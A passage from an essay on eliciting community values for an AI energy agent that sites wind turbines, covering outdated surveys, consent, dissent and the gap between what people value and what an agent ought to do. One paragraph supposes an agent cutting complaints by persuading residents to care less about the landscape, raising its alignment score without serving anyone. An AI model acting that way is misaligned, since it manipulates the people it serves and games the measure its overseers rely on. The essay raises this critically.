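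Abia and colleagues describe earlier work in which Marc Serramia and colleagues combined participants' votes on a budget with a value system for the whole society. The resulting budgets largely satisfied both participants and non-participants. This result is promising for a council with a representative survey, but a value system estimated from the same volunteers who voted could not correct for the people who did not participate.

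Elicited values can also become outdated. The residents who filled in the survey may move away, and those who stay may change their minds after a winter of high prices. In *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026) distinguish how fast circumstances change, how fast an organisation revises its norms, and how fast people's priorities change. People may stop trusting norms that lag behind, but they can't coordinate if the norms change too quickly.

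Ajmeri and colleagues propose watching for signs that a system's norms no longer fit people's values. A single violation may be noise, but repeated violations or complaints should prompt a review. The organisation can then revise the norm, or people can reconsider their own priorities. The paper is a research agenda, so it offers no tested threshold for when to act. The town could set a simple rule, such as repeating the survey before any contract longer than five years or whenever energy prices rise by a third.

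Their proposal also carries a risk because it includes influencing people's values to bring values and norms into line. An energy agent could then reduce complaints about turbines by persuading residents to care less about the landscape. It would score better on alignment without serving anyone better. Ajmeri and colleagues say that reflection should not undermine autonomy. One safeguard would be to let the agent ask people to reconsider their values, but not to count any resulting agreement as a success.

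### Consent and dissent

For Liscio and colleagues, value inference is legitimate only if stakeholders consent to it and have a way to dispute the results. Commenting on wind turbines does not give the council permission to estimate a person's values, let alone to use the estimate to decide about parking. The council should therefore ask for consent to the inference itself and name the decisions it will inform.

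Residents can dissent in several ways, and each needs a different response. If a resident says the estimate of their values is wrong, the council can correct it. If a resident doesn't want a value profile at all, the council should delete it. If a resident accepts the profile but rejects the decision, they need a person with the authority to reconsider it. The tolerances in *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* let people stay out of an agreement, but someone left in a group of one gains no influence over where the turbines go.

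### Should an agent serve the values people hold?

Even a perfect survey would show only what residents value, not what the agent ought to do. Most residents might sincerely want every turbine placed beside the smallest village, or want to deny solar subsidies to newcomers. The philosopher David Hume observed that writers often move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining the step, and designers can easily make the same mistake when they turn survey results into goals for an agent.

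Supporters can reply that a fair procedure gives the result authority, just as a council can act on a vote without proving that the voters are right. Liscio and colleagues connect legitimacy with stakeholders' belief that the overall procedure is fair. But people can believe a procedure is fair when it isn't, especially if those it harms took no part. A consultation also has less authority than an election, because residents who rate the importance of the landscape have not voted on where to build.

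Klingefjord and colleagues would look for the values that people consider wiser, rather than just count the ones they hold. This might filter out some prejudices that people would abandon if they reflected on them. Someone still has to decide what counts as good reflection, and in the researchers' trial a language model wrote the stories that participants judged.

Designers can also set limits that no ranking may override, such as equal treatment of newcomers. These limits address both examples directly. Designers who set them also accept the objection, because the limits rest on law or moral argument rather than on the survey.

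Elicitation is still useful despite this objection, because an agent that chooses between options has to weigh them somehow, and if nobody asks the residents, the weights will reflect the designer's assumptions. Elicited values are good evidence of what people would lose from a decision and who would object to it, but they are a poor reason by themselves for imposing that loss on someone else.

Someone accountable must therefore decide how to turn a finding about values into a design requirement. The council should record the finding and the requirement separately. For example, the finding might be that most residents under the ridge rank landscape first, and the requirement that the agent may not recommend turbines within a kilometre of homes without a public vote. The same record should include the choice between the median and the midpoint, because residents' weights can't determine how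 to combine those weights.

If the finding turns out to rest on a detector's mistake, the council can see which requirements depend on it. If the finding is right but residents object to the one-kilometre rule, they are disputing the council's judgement, and a more accurate detector would not settle the disagreement.
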